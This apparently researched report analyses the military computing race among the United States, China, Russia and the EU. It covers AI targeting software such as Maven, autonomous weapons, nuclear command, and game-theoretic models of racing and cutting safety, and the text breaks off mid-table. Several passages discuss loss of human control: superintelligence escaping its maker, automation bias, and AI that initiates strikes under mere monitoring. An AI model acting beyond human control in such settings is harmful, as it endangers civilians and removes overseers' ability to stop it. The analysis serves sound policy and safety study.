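# The military computing race between the United States, China, Russia and the European Union, and its effect on safety

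## The four powers and the military computing they compete over

The United States, China, Russia and the European Union are all building up their military computing, meaning the computers, software and AI models used for defence, from chips and data centres to weapons and command software. Much of it is used for office work. Controlling systems, which direct forces or weapons or advise the people who do, matter most for safety. They include command software, autonomous weapons and nuclear command systems, and would also include a general AI able to run a military campaign.

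Officials and journalists usually call this effort a race, meaning that each side speeds up because it sees the others speeding up or expects them to. US officials described a clear case in *Mutually automated destruction*, a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express in April 2026. In September 2025 China paraded drones that can fly autonomously into battle alongside fighter jets. Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme was behind and pressed companies to hurry, and the defence start-up Anduril began production at a factory in Ohio three months early. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons, doubts that "race" is the right word. He told the reporters that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and nobody talks about an electricity arms race. If he is right, armies would adopt useful software even without a rival,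 so fast adoption alone does not prove that they are racing.

### Four layers of system

Command and control is the people, procedures and machines through which commanders learn what is happening and give orders. The most widespread AI in command and control is the decision-support system, software that proposes targets, plans or assessments for a person to approve or reject. The best-known example is the American Maven Smart System, built mainly by the data company Palantir. According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), such software takes in data of every kind, extracts what each user needs, lets users build their own displays, automates parts of carrying out a decision, shares one picture among many people and connects to older systems. None of these functions is specific to targeting, and the paper applies them to ammunition supply and to the 72-hour cycle for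 planning air sorties. It also mentions Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is close to the definition in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the main American policy on the subject. Such weapons are not new. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone that from the early 1990s could find and destroy radar emitters unaided. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets or the specific group of targets that an operator has picked. The boundary between the two is not always clear. If a commander sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks and the tanks scatter before it arrives, the directive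 does not make clear whether the swarm may hunt them down one by one based on the commander's original choice. How much a weapon does without an operator depends on policy as much as engineering. Anduril's Altius drone can fly a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide on each attack.

Nuclear warning and command is a separate layer of military computing because its errors could be irreversible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) cites estimates that the American apparatus consists of more than 200 separate systems. These include the early-warning network that tells a president whether missiles are on their way. The apparatus must always let an authorised order through and must never allow an unauthorised or accidental launch,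 and these two requirements are in tension. AI is already used in some components, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. American officers quoted in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* want it to speed up decisions and the passing of orders, but insist that a machine alone will never decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

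The newest layer is frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, adapted for defence. Anthropic's Claude was the first on American classified networks, where it was used inside Maven. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, a model of this kind lets an analyst ask questions in ordinary language and can search thousands of detections for patterns over time. Superintelligence, the stage beyond frontier models, means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, but since late September 2026 American official texts have used the word for AI in general. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was talking about tools that armies already own when he credited "superintelligence" with helping to spread cheap precision weapons. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*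 reports the remark, which he made that September while announcing an Autonomous Warfare Command.

### One target, from sensor to strike

A drone or satellite might photograph a truck-mounted missile launcher parked at the edge of a wood. The image joins a large stream of data. In 2024, the Maven installation at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. A computer-vision model marks the shape with a yellow box on an analyst's screen. The analyst can reject the label if the object is, for example, a tractor or a decoy, and this is the earliest point at which a person can stop the strike.

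*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the set order of steps that follows, drawing on the exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven. After finding and identifying the launcher, the staff fix its position, check that it is a lawful target, rank it against other targets and assign it to a unit that can fire. Software is now used in nearly all of these steps. It shows friendly forces and civilian populations on the same map, and a recommendation algorithm ranks the available aircraft or batteries by time to strike, distance and fuel. The request then goes up the chain of command, where someone approves or refuses it.

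People usually call this approval requirement a "human in the loop", meaning that a system cannot use force until a person approves. The weak point of this arrangement is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when there is reason to doubt it.

After approval, the order goes to the shooter, and this part of the chain is also getting shorter. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, by Rozouvan for the defence publisher Janes, reports that Palantir's software can send the target straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, so the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. The pilot is then the last person who can stop the strike before release, and whether anyone can intervene afterwards depends on the weapon. Finally, sensors assess the damage and the result goes back into the system.

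With Maven, about 20 people matched the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hoped to reach a thousand decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate, 20 people who shared the decisions equally and did nothing else would have 72 seconds for each, and a single commander reviewing them all would have less than four. The journalist Katrina Manson concludes that commanders still make the final call but are becoming less able to cross-check (GZERO Media, 2026).

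An April 2026 revision of American doctrine, which Bloomberg described in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, also envisages future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At present, nothing happens until a person acts. Under monitoring, the action would go ahead unless a person stepped in, so a tired or distracted supervisor would let it proceed instead of holding it up. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

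### The four powers

The United States is the largest military power by a wide margin. It spent $954 billion on its military in 2025, a third of the world total, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026). It holds about 3,700 usable nuclear warheads, and it and China lead in frontier AI.

China ranks second in military spending, at an estimated $336 billion. It has about 620 nuclear warheads, far fewer than the United States or Russia, but is adding them faster than any other country. Chatham House, a London research institute, places China and the United States firmly ahead of all other countries in AI research, investment and computing power.

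Russia spent an estimated $190 billion on its military, or 7.5 per cent of its national output. It has the largest usable nuclear stockpile, about 4,400 warheads, but is not comparably strong in frontier AI. Its position depends on those warheads and on what its forces have learned in Ukraine.

The European Union does not command an army. Its member states raise and command the forces and pay most of the bills, while the Union can fund, coordinate and regulate. SIPRI therefore gives no EU total, but the five biggest spenders among the members (Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Spain) together spend about $317 billion, not far short of China's total. France is the only member with nuclear weapons, and has 290 usable warheads. The Union is building up its own defence industry in AI, but it is well behind the leaders.

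The competition is multipolar, meaning that the choices of more than two powers affect the outcome, but the four powers fall into two pairs. Most EU states are allied with the United States through NATO, and some NATO members use Maven themselves. Russia and China are partners, and Vladimir Putin was Xi Jinping's guest at the parade that alarmed the Pentagon. Neither pair acts as one, however. European governments are rearming against Russia, but also because they doubt Washington's commitment to them.

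Each of these powers can sincerely call its own programme defensive and still contribute to a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make others less secure and lead them to respond. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, sees a self-reinforcing cycle of this sort among the great powers today, in SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). With several powers involved, a system that the United States builds with China in mind also worries Russia.

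### Three finishing lines

Talk of winning the AI race runs together three goals that reward quite different behaviour.

Most of the money and software described above is meant to speed up battlefield decisions. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, spoke of helping leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Because what matters is being faster than the opponent, the race has no end point, and a lead in capability lasts only until the next competitor catches up. A country can also lead without having the best model in the world. Chatham House distinguishes the race to develop frontier AI from the races to spread AI through an economy and to find uses for it, and expects China and smaller players to do better in the last two.

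A state has secure nuclear deterrence if it can retaliate whatever the enemy does first. Several powers can have it at once, and a state with 620 warheads may have it against one with 3,700. Haste does little to secure it. The standard for American attack warning, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, lists "unambiguous" and "reliable" before "timely". Fear that a rival's computers will find hidden launchers or break into the command network could still drive a race, since a rival's progress can take away a state's deterrent.

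The race would have a finishing line if general AI gave its holder control over the other powers. Putin had something like this in mind in 2017, when he declared that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". General AI is the only military technology for which coming first might settle the competition for good, so it is the only one for which a government could convince itself that almost any risk is worth taking. It is uncertain whether such a finishing line exists, and Horowitz's comparison of AI with electricity suggests that it does not, but believing in one is enough to change how a government behaves. The argument for haste makes some sense for general AI, much less for a targeting program, and hardly any for a missile-warning system.

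### Three routes to unsafe deployment

Unsafe deployment means putting a system into use before testing, limits or human oversight have reduced its risk of serious failure to a level its users would accept if they had no rival. No army demands zero risk, and the U.S. Department of Defense directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission. The definition here excludes rivalry because what counts as acceptable can shift when an adversary seems to be pulling ahead. The directive also allows the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review of autonomous weapons in cases of urgent military need.

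The most familiar way a military computing race can reduce safety is through too little testing. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data. War produces many such settings, some of them created deliberately by the enemy. During Maven's development, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed. They were working beside the engineers on a 90-day cycle of building and testing, and the engineers improved it. Speed can therefore help safety, because a fast cycle with real users can find faults that a slow one misses, but it is dangerous to field a system first and find its faults in combat.

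Human control can be too weak even when a person formally approves every strike, if that person lacks the time, information or inclination to refuse. American rules have two gaps here. The first is that the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The second is that the directive governs weapons, not the software that recommends targets. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, considers this a serious omission because such software already shapes decisions to kill. In June 2026, after a presidential memorandum had ordered a rewrite of the directive within 90 days, US senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about both problems. He asked what would offset the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened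 testing or reduced human judgment (Gallego, 2026).

Military systems can also act too fast for leaders to manage a crisis, even when every system works as designed. Leaders need time to ask whether an attack was an accident, to call the other side and to wait. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to doubt the report. *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, by Nazir and Imtiaz, opens with this scene. If both sides automate their responses, that time may disappear. Neither side can rule this out by testing its own systems, because the outcome also depends on the other side's. NTI (2025), an American group that works on nuclear risks, raises a related worry that a human in the loop may be necessary for nuclear security but not sufficient.

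### What could count as evidence

No one can directly observe what an army would have accepted without a rival, so answering the question requires several kinds of indirect evidence.

Researchers use formal models to work out which assumptions would lead a sensible competitor to give up safety for speed, and which would lead it to hold back. They study history to learn whether states in earlier arms races gave up safety for speed, and what happened to the computers those states came to rely on. Experiments measure what people do when they face a rival or receive a machine's advice. Simulations test how language models behave as advisers or leaders in a crisis, which matters more as armies install them.

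Official documents and budgets show what each power has promised and paid for, and whether it cites a rival as the reason to hurry. Use in war shows which systems work, how they fail and how much their human operators really decide. The record of negotiations shows which limits rivals have been willing to accept. Much of that record comes from Geneva, where governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

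## Models of how rival powers react to one another

States keep pace with one another largely because none of them can be sure what a rival's weapons are for. The result is the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950. He traced it to the lack of any authority above states that could protect them. The dilemma can leave all of them poorer and no safer. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when defensive weapons look like offensive ones. Defensive military software is hard to tell from offensive software, because a program that tracks missile launchers to warn of an attack could also help to plan one.

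In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, applied the same reasoning to computers. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) quotes him asking what the United States would do if its rivals' machines were "able to make decisions faster, even if they're bad". If the United States automates as well, every side loses some control over its forces and none gains a lasting advantage.

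Making a rival less secure can make sense, since it may deter an attack. But the rival may respond, which can restore the old balance at greater expense or leave both sides with a more brutal kind of war. Scharre gives the example of poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly out of fear of French work on gas. It added to the suffering on both sides without giving either a significant advantage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI poses a further problem because analysts cannot count it as they count planes and missiles, so governments are likely to disagree about who is ahead.

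### Three games

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses game theory to model two countries that each choose either to keep to a baseline pace or to accelerate and give less weight to risk. The first to reach general AI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x, below one half, of coming first. If either accelerates, the danger this creates reduces both countries' payoffs by c.

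Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. Two countries that hold their pace can each expect 60. Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by 16, to 76, before it pays the cost. If c is 10, the payoffs are these, with power 1's first in each cell:

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Power 2 holds its pace | Power 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Power 1 holds its pace** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **Power 1 accelerates** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

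Power 1 does better by accelerating whatever power 2 does, and the same is true of power 2. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, when they could have had 60 each by holding back. The table describes real governments only if they believe that an advantage over their rival is worth more than the shared danger of pursuing it. Many officers plausibly believe this about targeting software. Promises have little effect in a Prisoner's Dilemma because each side gains by breaking them. Policy has to change the payoffs, either by penalising whoever accelerates or by narrowing the gap between the payoffs for finishing first and second.

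If the shared cost rises to 20 and nothing else changes, the game is different:

| Stag Hunt | Power 2 holds its pace | Power 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Power 1 holds its pace** | 60, 60 | 24, 56 |
| **Power 1 accelerates** | 56, 24 | 40, 40 |

This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. A power no longer gains by accelerating alone, but accelerating is still its best reply to a rival that accelerates. It is therefore stable for both powers to hold their pace or for both to accelerate, and the outcome depends on trust. With these numbers, a power should hold its pace only if it is more than 80 per cent confident that its rival will do the same (16 divided by 20). If the shared loss were 160 instead of 20, 10 per cent would be enough.

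Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a game of this kind, because a technology able to overpower every other military would also invite a preventive attack, threaten its own maker if it escaped control, and give whoever ran it the means to end democracy at home. Under their illustrative payoffs, read in the way that fits their description of the game, each power needs only about 11 per cent confidence that the other will hold back in order to do the same. This supports a policy of verification, since a power that can see the other holding back has no reason to cheat. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

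However, restraint in a Stag Hunt is fragile. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that decides to build superintelligence because it sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar problem with nuclear warning. In its example, a country loses 2 units to retaliation if it strikes first and nothing if there is peace. But if the enemy is going to strike anyway, the country loses 4 units by going first and 5 by waiting. A false alarm from a computer could therefore push a government that wants peace towards attacking.

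Chicken takes its name from the dare in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses face. Abraham and colleagues mention that two countries accelerating might create more danger than one. If the cost is 10 when one accelerates and 40 when both do, their model turns into Chicken:

| Chicken | Power 2 holds its pace | Power 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Power 1 holds its pace** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
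| **Power 1 accelerates** | 66, 34 | 20, 20 |

Each power wants to accelerate only if the other will hold back. Governments in this game believe they could survive falling behind but that a two-sided race would be a disaster. If neither knows who will hold back, the balanced strategy is for each to accelerate 30 per cent of the time, so both accelerate together 9 per cent of the time.

A player can win at Chicken by showing the other side that it can no longer swerve. The American strategist Herman Kahn described a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Handing a military response to a computer could do the same. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. If both sides automate their responses, neither can back down. The sensible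 policy in Chicken is to keep people in place with the authority and time to stop a response, and to avoid public commitments that make retreat humiliating.

Governments also make these choices repeatedly, which can sustain restraint even in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a repeated version of the RAND model, general AI may arrive in any round, and a country that accelerates sets off a permanent race from the next round on. With the payoffs in the first table, and if both paces earn the same from ordinary progress before general AI arrives, restraint holds as long as the chance of its arrival in any one round is below 62.5 per cent (10 divided by 16). A round lasts as long as the rival needs to notice and respond, so slow detection makes accelerating more attractive.

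### Richardson's equation and four powers

All three games have two players, and neither player can build up its forces by degrees. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who had served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, devised equations that allow for both. For n powers, the rate at which power i's arms change is:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ kᵢⱼxⱼ − aᵢxᵢ + gᵢ, where j runs over every power except i

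Here x is a power's level of arms, and kᵢⱼ is how strongly power i reacts to power j's arms. The coefficient a is how much the burden of a power's own arms slows its buildup. The constant g represents grievances and ambitions that would make a power arm even if nobody else did.

If all the powers are alike, arms stop growing when each power reaches g / (a − (n−1)k). This happens only if (n−1)k is smaller than a, meaning that a power's rivals together push its arms up less strongly than its own costs hold them down. With k at 0.4 and a at 1, two powers level off at 1.67g and three at 5g. With four powers, arms never level off, even though no power is more hostile than before, because the additional rival raises (n−1)k to 1.2, which exceeds a. Arms eventually grow at a rate of 0.2 per unit of time, doubling about every three and a half units, until money runs out or something else outside the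 equation stops the growth.

The four powers in the present competition do not all react to one another equally, though, because they fall into two pairs. If the coefficients between the United States and the EU, and between Russia and China, are zero, each power reacts to two rivals instead of three, the combined pull falls to 0.8, and the race settles at 5g. Other line-ups give other results:

| Line-up (k = 0.4 between rivals, a = 1) | Where the race settles |
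|---|---|
| Two rivals | 1.67g each |
| Three rivals | 5g each |
| Four rivals | never |
| Two pairs, partners ignore each other's arms | 5g each |
| Two pairs, partners react to each other at 0.1 | 10g each |
| Two pairs, partners react to each other at 0.2 or more | never |
| Two pairs, and China and the EU also ignore each other | US and Russia 3.18g, China and the EU 2.27g |

The calming effect of alliances therefore depends on how far partners trust each other. European governments that rearm partly because they doubt Washington may simply have a higher g. If they also begin to build forces in response to American ones, the coefficient between allies rises above zero, and a value of 0.2 is enough to cancel the calming effect.

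An increase in one power's arms can also lead its ally to arm more. Suppose the four powers form two allied pairs, and allies do not react to each other's arms. If one power's g rises by 1, perhaps because a new government is more ambitious, its own arms end up 1.89 higher and each rival's 1.11 higher. Its ally's arms end up 0.89 higher because the ally reacts to the rivals' increase.

Free-riding between allies has the opposite effect. In 1966 the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser showed why smaller allies tend to leave defence to larger ones, since they enjoy much of the protection whoever pays. Free-riding makes the coefficient between partners negative in Richardson's equation. At −0.2, the two pairs settle at 2.5g each, half the level they reach when partners ignore each other. The United States has long complained about European free-riding, but in this model it dampens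 the race. The equation leaves out the safety risk that an ally takes when it relies on a partner's software, and therefore on the partner's testing.

The rivals also rely on some of the same factories, which complicates these models further. Scharre pointed out in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that the most advanced chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. American export controls cover chips made there for Chinese designers because the factories rely on US technology. Such a chokepoint lets one power directly slow another's build-up, which Richardson's equation does not include. It may also deepen the grievance that g represents, and it gives both sides another reason to care who controls Taiwan. The United States has not used the chokepoint consistently. Rendall and colleagues note that it has allowed exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

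### Whether several poles are safer than two

Political scientists have disagreed since the 1960s about whether a world with two great powers is safer than one with four. Richardson's arithmetic seems to show that it is, but Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued in 1964 that having more great powers makes the world more stable. Four powers form six pairs instead of one, so a state may need help on one issue from its rival on another. Each state can also give only part of its attention to any single rival, which makes a quarrel between two of them less likely to escalate out of control.

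Kenneth Waltz took the opposite view, first in 1964 and at length in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that two superpowers know who the threat is, watch each other closely and rely on their own efforts more than on allies. With several powers, each may misjudge who will side with whom, or leave a common danger for others to deal with. Waltz accepted that two powers tend to overreact to each other, but thought overreaction less dangerous than miscalculation. In his view, two superpowers could therefore have a fierce arms race and still avoid a great war. Both sides of the debate used "stability" to mean chiefly the avoidance of major war and the survival of the system, whereas Richardson's condition is about whether arms stop growing.

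The disagreement about arms is over how k changes when another power joins. If attention is limited, as Deutsch and Singer argue, a state with three rivals might react to each only a third as strongly as it would to a lone rival. The combined pull then stays at 0.4, and four powers settle at 1.67g, as two do. This is more plausible for weapons tied to a place, such as a tank division on the Polish border that does not threaten Beijing, than for software. A government can use a better targeting program or a more capable frontier model against any rival, so each rival has reason to respond to it at full strength. This suggests that a race in military computing would be closer than a race in tanks to the case where k does not fall, though it does not settle Waltz's question about war.

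### The objection that this is no arms race

Scharre denies that military AI is an arms race, using the definition of the political scientist Michael Wallace, who reserved the term for rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25. Scharre cites a Bloomberg Government estimate that AI research and development took $5 billion of the Pentagon's budget in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of the total. He held to this view in the 2025 interview, saying that AI was "not even a priority" at about 1 per cent of the budget, a figure he took from a Bloomberg count that was by then some years old.

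The figures are weaker evidence against an arms race than they seem. Wallace's test concerns growth in spending, while 0.7 per cent is a share of it, so a budget line of that size could double in a year and raise total spending by only 0.7 per cent. Most investment in AI is private, and Scharre argues that counting it would further weaken the case for an arms race because little of it goes into weapons. But armies now adapt commercial frontier models for defence, so some of the capability they compete over does not appear in their budgets as research.

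He instead describes the competition as a contest over adopting AI. He told 80,000 Hours that a lead of six to twelve months between American and Chinese laboratories means little if the US military is five or even ten years behind the frontier. The use of Claude inside Maven suggests that the lag is already far shorter in places. In his 2021 article, he also warned of an "arms race in speed", like predators and prey each evolving to outrun the other, and of a race to the bottom on safety if armies rush systems through testing. A race that can lead to unsafe deployment can happen without unusual growth in spending.

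*AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, objects to the word "arms" because AI is not a weapon, and argues that talk of a race is usually a way to press for more money or to attack those in office. According to an article in Lawfare, the metaphor implies a finishing line and turns every policy choice into a zero-sum sprint. In Richardson's equation, an army that buys software simply because it is useful has a high g, and one that buys because a rival has bought has a high k. Both produce rapid growth, but only the second is a race. The American response to China's drone parade suggests a high k, while much of the spending on ordinary office and logistics software probably belongs in g.

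The AI researcher Katja Grace has raised a different objection over several years. In a classic arms race, each side is better off armed whatever the other does, but if the technology might destroy its own maker, building it alone may be worse than nobody building it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* credits her with this point and calculates how high the risk must be for that to hold. Let W be the value of winning, D the size of the loss if the AI escapes control, and P the chance that it does. Building while the other side waits is a mistake once P exceeds W / (W + D). This threshold is 50 per cent if D equals W, 10 per cent if D is nine times W, and 1 per cent if D is 99 times W. It does not depend on how bad losing to the other side would be, though the worse that would be, the harder it is to trust them.

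A commenter on the post replied that the people in charge may value victory more than the argument assumes. An ageing leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing might accept a high risk for everyone. The argument also requires both governments to believe in the danger. RAND's model, by contrast, assumes that somebody will build general AI in any case, so holding back only means building it more slowly. Above all, a Stag Hunt can still end in a race. Grace's objection shows that governments that fear losing control have a stable alternative to racing, but they may not trust each other enough to take it. The objection also hardly applies to targeting software, because its failures do not threaten to destroy the state that uses it.

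Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, based on its public statements and behaviour. They suspect that American companies and officials have done much to create the story that it is. If the game is a Stag Hunt, this story is dangerous even if it is false, because a Chinese government that hears often enough that Washington is racing has reason to start racing too. Their doubt is about superintelligence and does not extend to drones or command software.

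### What reaction models cannot show

These models show what follows if states react in a given way, but not whether they do. When a is 1, four mutual rivals settle at 10g if k is 0.3 and never settle if it is 0.34. Nobody can measure k that precisely for a technology on which even the Pentagon, according to Scharre, lacks a good spending figure. Richardson also kept his coefficients constant, but governments change their minds, bluff and lose elections. In the RAND model, both countries have the same information and payoffs, and their governments direct what companies do. Each of these assumptions could be wrong for at least one of the four powers.

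The models also leave out accidents. Richardson's equation describes how weapons accumulate but not how they might misfire, and in the games the modeller sets the shared loss in advance as a fixed amount. Scharre gave 80,000 Hours an example of such an accident, in which an American and a Chinese drone, each with some autonomy, collide near Taiwan. He doubts that this alone would start a war, but fears that leaders might feel they had to respond to look strong. A reaction model can't be used to estimate how likely the collision is, or whether more testing would have prevented it. In the RAND game, a country that accelerates cannot choose how much safety to give up, because the amount is fixed.

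## Models of races in which safety costs speed

A government that hurries also has to decide how much testing to skip. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that decision for competing teams developing AI, but the reasoning applies to any race in which finishing first brings a large advantage. The paper first appeared as a report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then in a journal in 2016, and several later models extend it.

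### How a lead affects safety

Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and µ. The team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. At e = 0 the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

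Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the front-runner leads the next team by D. If the front-runner chooses safety s, the challenger can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − D. Overtaking is worth about s − D to the challenger, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the front-runner win is worth s(1 − e). The challenger therefore stays behind as long as

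s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, or more simply s ≤ D/e.

The front-runner chooses the highest safety level that still lets it win, which is its lead divided by the level of enmity (D/e), or 1 if D/e exceeds 1. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, it chooses 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.4. The challenger's payoff would then be 0.2 whether it overtook or stayed behind, so it has no reason to reduce its own safety to overtake.

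The overall danger depends on how large the lead is likely to be. When the capabilities of n powers fall at random between 0 and 1, the gap between the best and the second best averages 1/(n + 1). If µ and e are both 1, this average gap is also the front-runner's average level of safety. The chance of disaster is therefore two thirds with two powers, three quarters with three and four fifths with four. The paper's general formula for µ no larger than e, 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), gives the same figures. Adding competitors raises the risk even if they are no more hostile than the others, because someone is more likely to be close behind the leader.

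Lowering enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 67 to 42 per cent with two powers and from 80 to 61 per cent with four. The model uses the same enmity for all teams, which does not fit two allied pairs, but its reasoning extends to unequal enmities. Each trailing team then sets a limit on how safe the leader can be before that team tries to overtake, and the lowest limit applies. Suppose the United States leads the European Union by 0.1 and China by 0.2, and e is 0.2 between allies and 1 between rivals. The EU would try to overtake only if American safety rose above 0.5, but China would do so at anything above 0.2. American safety would therefore be limited to 0.2, even with an ally in second place.

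In this model a longer lead always makes the front-runner safer. By contrast, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a lead can increase risk when two states can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not use the technology unless it catches up. A very hostile state that is fairly close behind deploys it despite the risk, and the shared risk then falls if that state catches up. Export controls that keep a hostile rival a short distance behind could therefore be more dangerous than a close race or a very long lead.

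### Whether it is safer not to know

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know no one's capability, including their own. In the second case, each team has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε/n to the team's chance of winning and then causing a disaster. The gain equals the loss at s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) exceeds 1, teams choose full safety.

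Their formulas give these chances of disaster at full enmity. When µ is 4, skill matters much more than skipping precautions.

| Competitors | µ = 1, nobody knows anything | µ = 1, each knows its own capability | µ = 1, everyone knows everything | µ = 4, nobody knows anything | µ = 4, each knows its own capability | µ = 4, everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% | 0% | 8% | 23% |
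| 3 | 67% | 75% | 75% | 0% | 11% | 32% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 39% |

Knowledge about rivals is dangerous here because it lets the leader see when another team is close behind. Without it, only teams that know they are weak take large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When µ and e are both low, however, knowledge about rivals lowers the risk. If both are 0.2, two teams face an 89 per cent risk when each knows only its own capability and 67 per cent when everything is public.

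Adding teams always increases the danger when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and when every team knows them all, unless the teams are already completely safe. Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.25 per cent with four, because a weak team taking chances is less likely to win. This is a weak argument for having more powers in the race, because governments spy on each other and companies advertise their best models, so teams know something about their rivals' capabilities.

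In all these cases the highest score wins for certain. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption and models two states competing for a dangerous new military technology. A state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−m × its lead in score)), where m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, the chance is 55 per cent if m is 1 and 98 per cent if m is 20. The race is usually more dangerous when m is higher, because a state gains more from a small cut in safety.

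When luck plays a part, public knowledge is often safer. Two states may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect outweighs the second unless m is high. They expect m to be high when the new technology is another version of an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching for something that works. By that reasoning, openness would do more good in a race to invent general AI than in a race to improve a targeting program.

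### A race of many steps

Armies usually skip safety precautions over years, through many separate decisions. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which a player needs a fixed number of steps to reach a prize and works safely or unsafely at each one. Unsafe work is cheaper and s times as fast, so at s = 1.5 a player who always works unsafely finishes in two thirds of the time. The risk of a setback that wipes out all of a player's gains rises in proportion to the share of steps done unsafely. If the probability is p for a player who never takes precautions, it is p/2 for one who skips them half the time.

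When the prize is close and large, the small earnings along the way hardly matter. Count the reward per unit of time for each of two safe players as 1. An unsafe player who races a safe one takes the whole prize sooner, which is worth 2s(1 − p), and the safe player gets almost nothing. Two unsafe players get s(1 − p) each. With s at 1.5 and p at 0.5, the rewards are:

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
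|---|---|---|
| **Player works safely** | 1 | about 0 |
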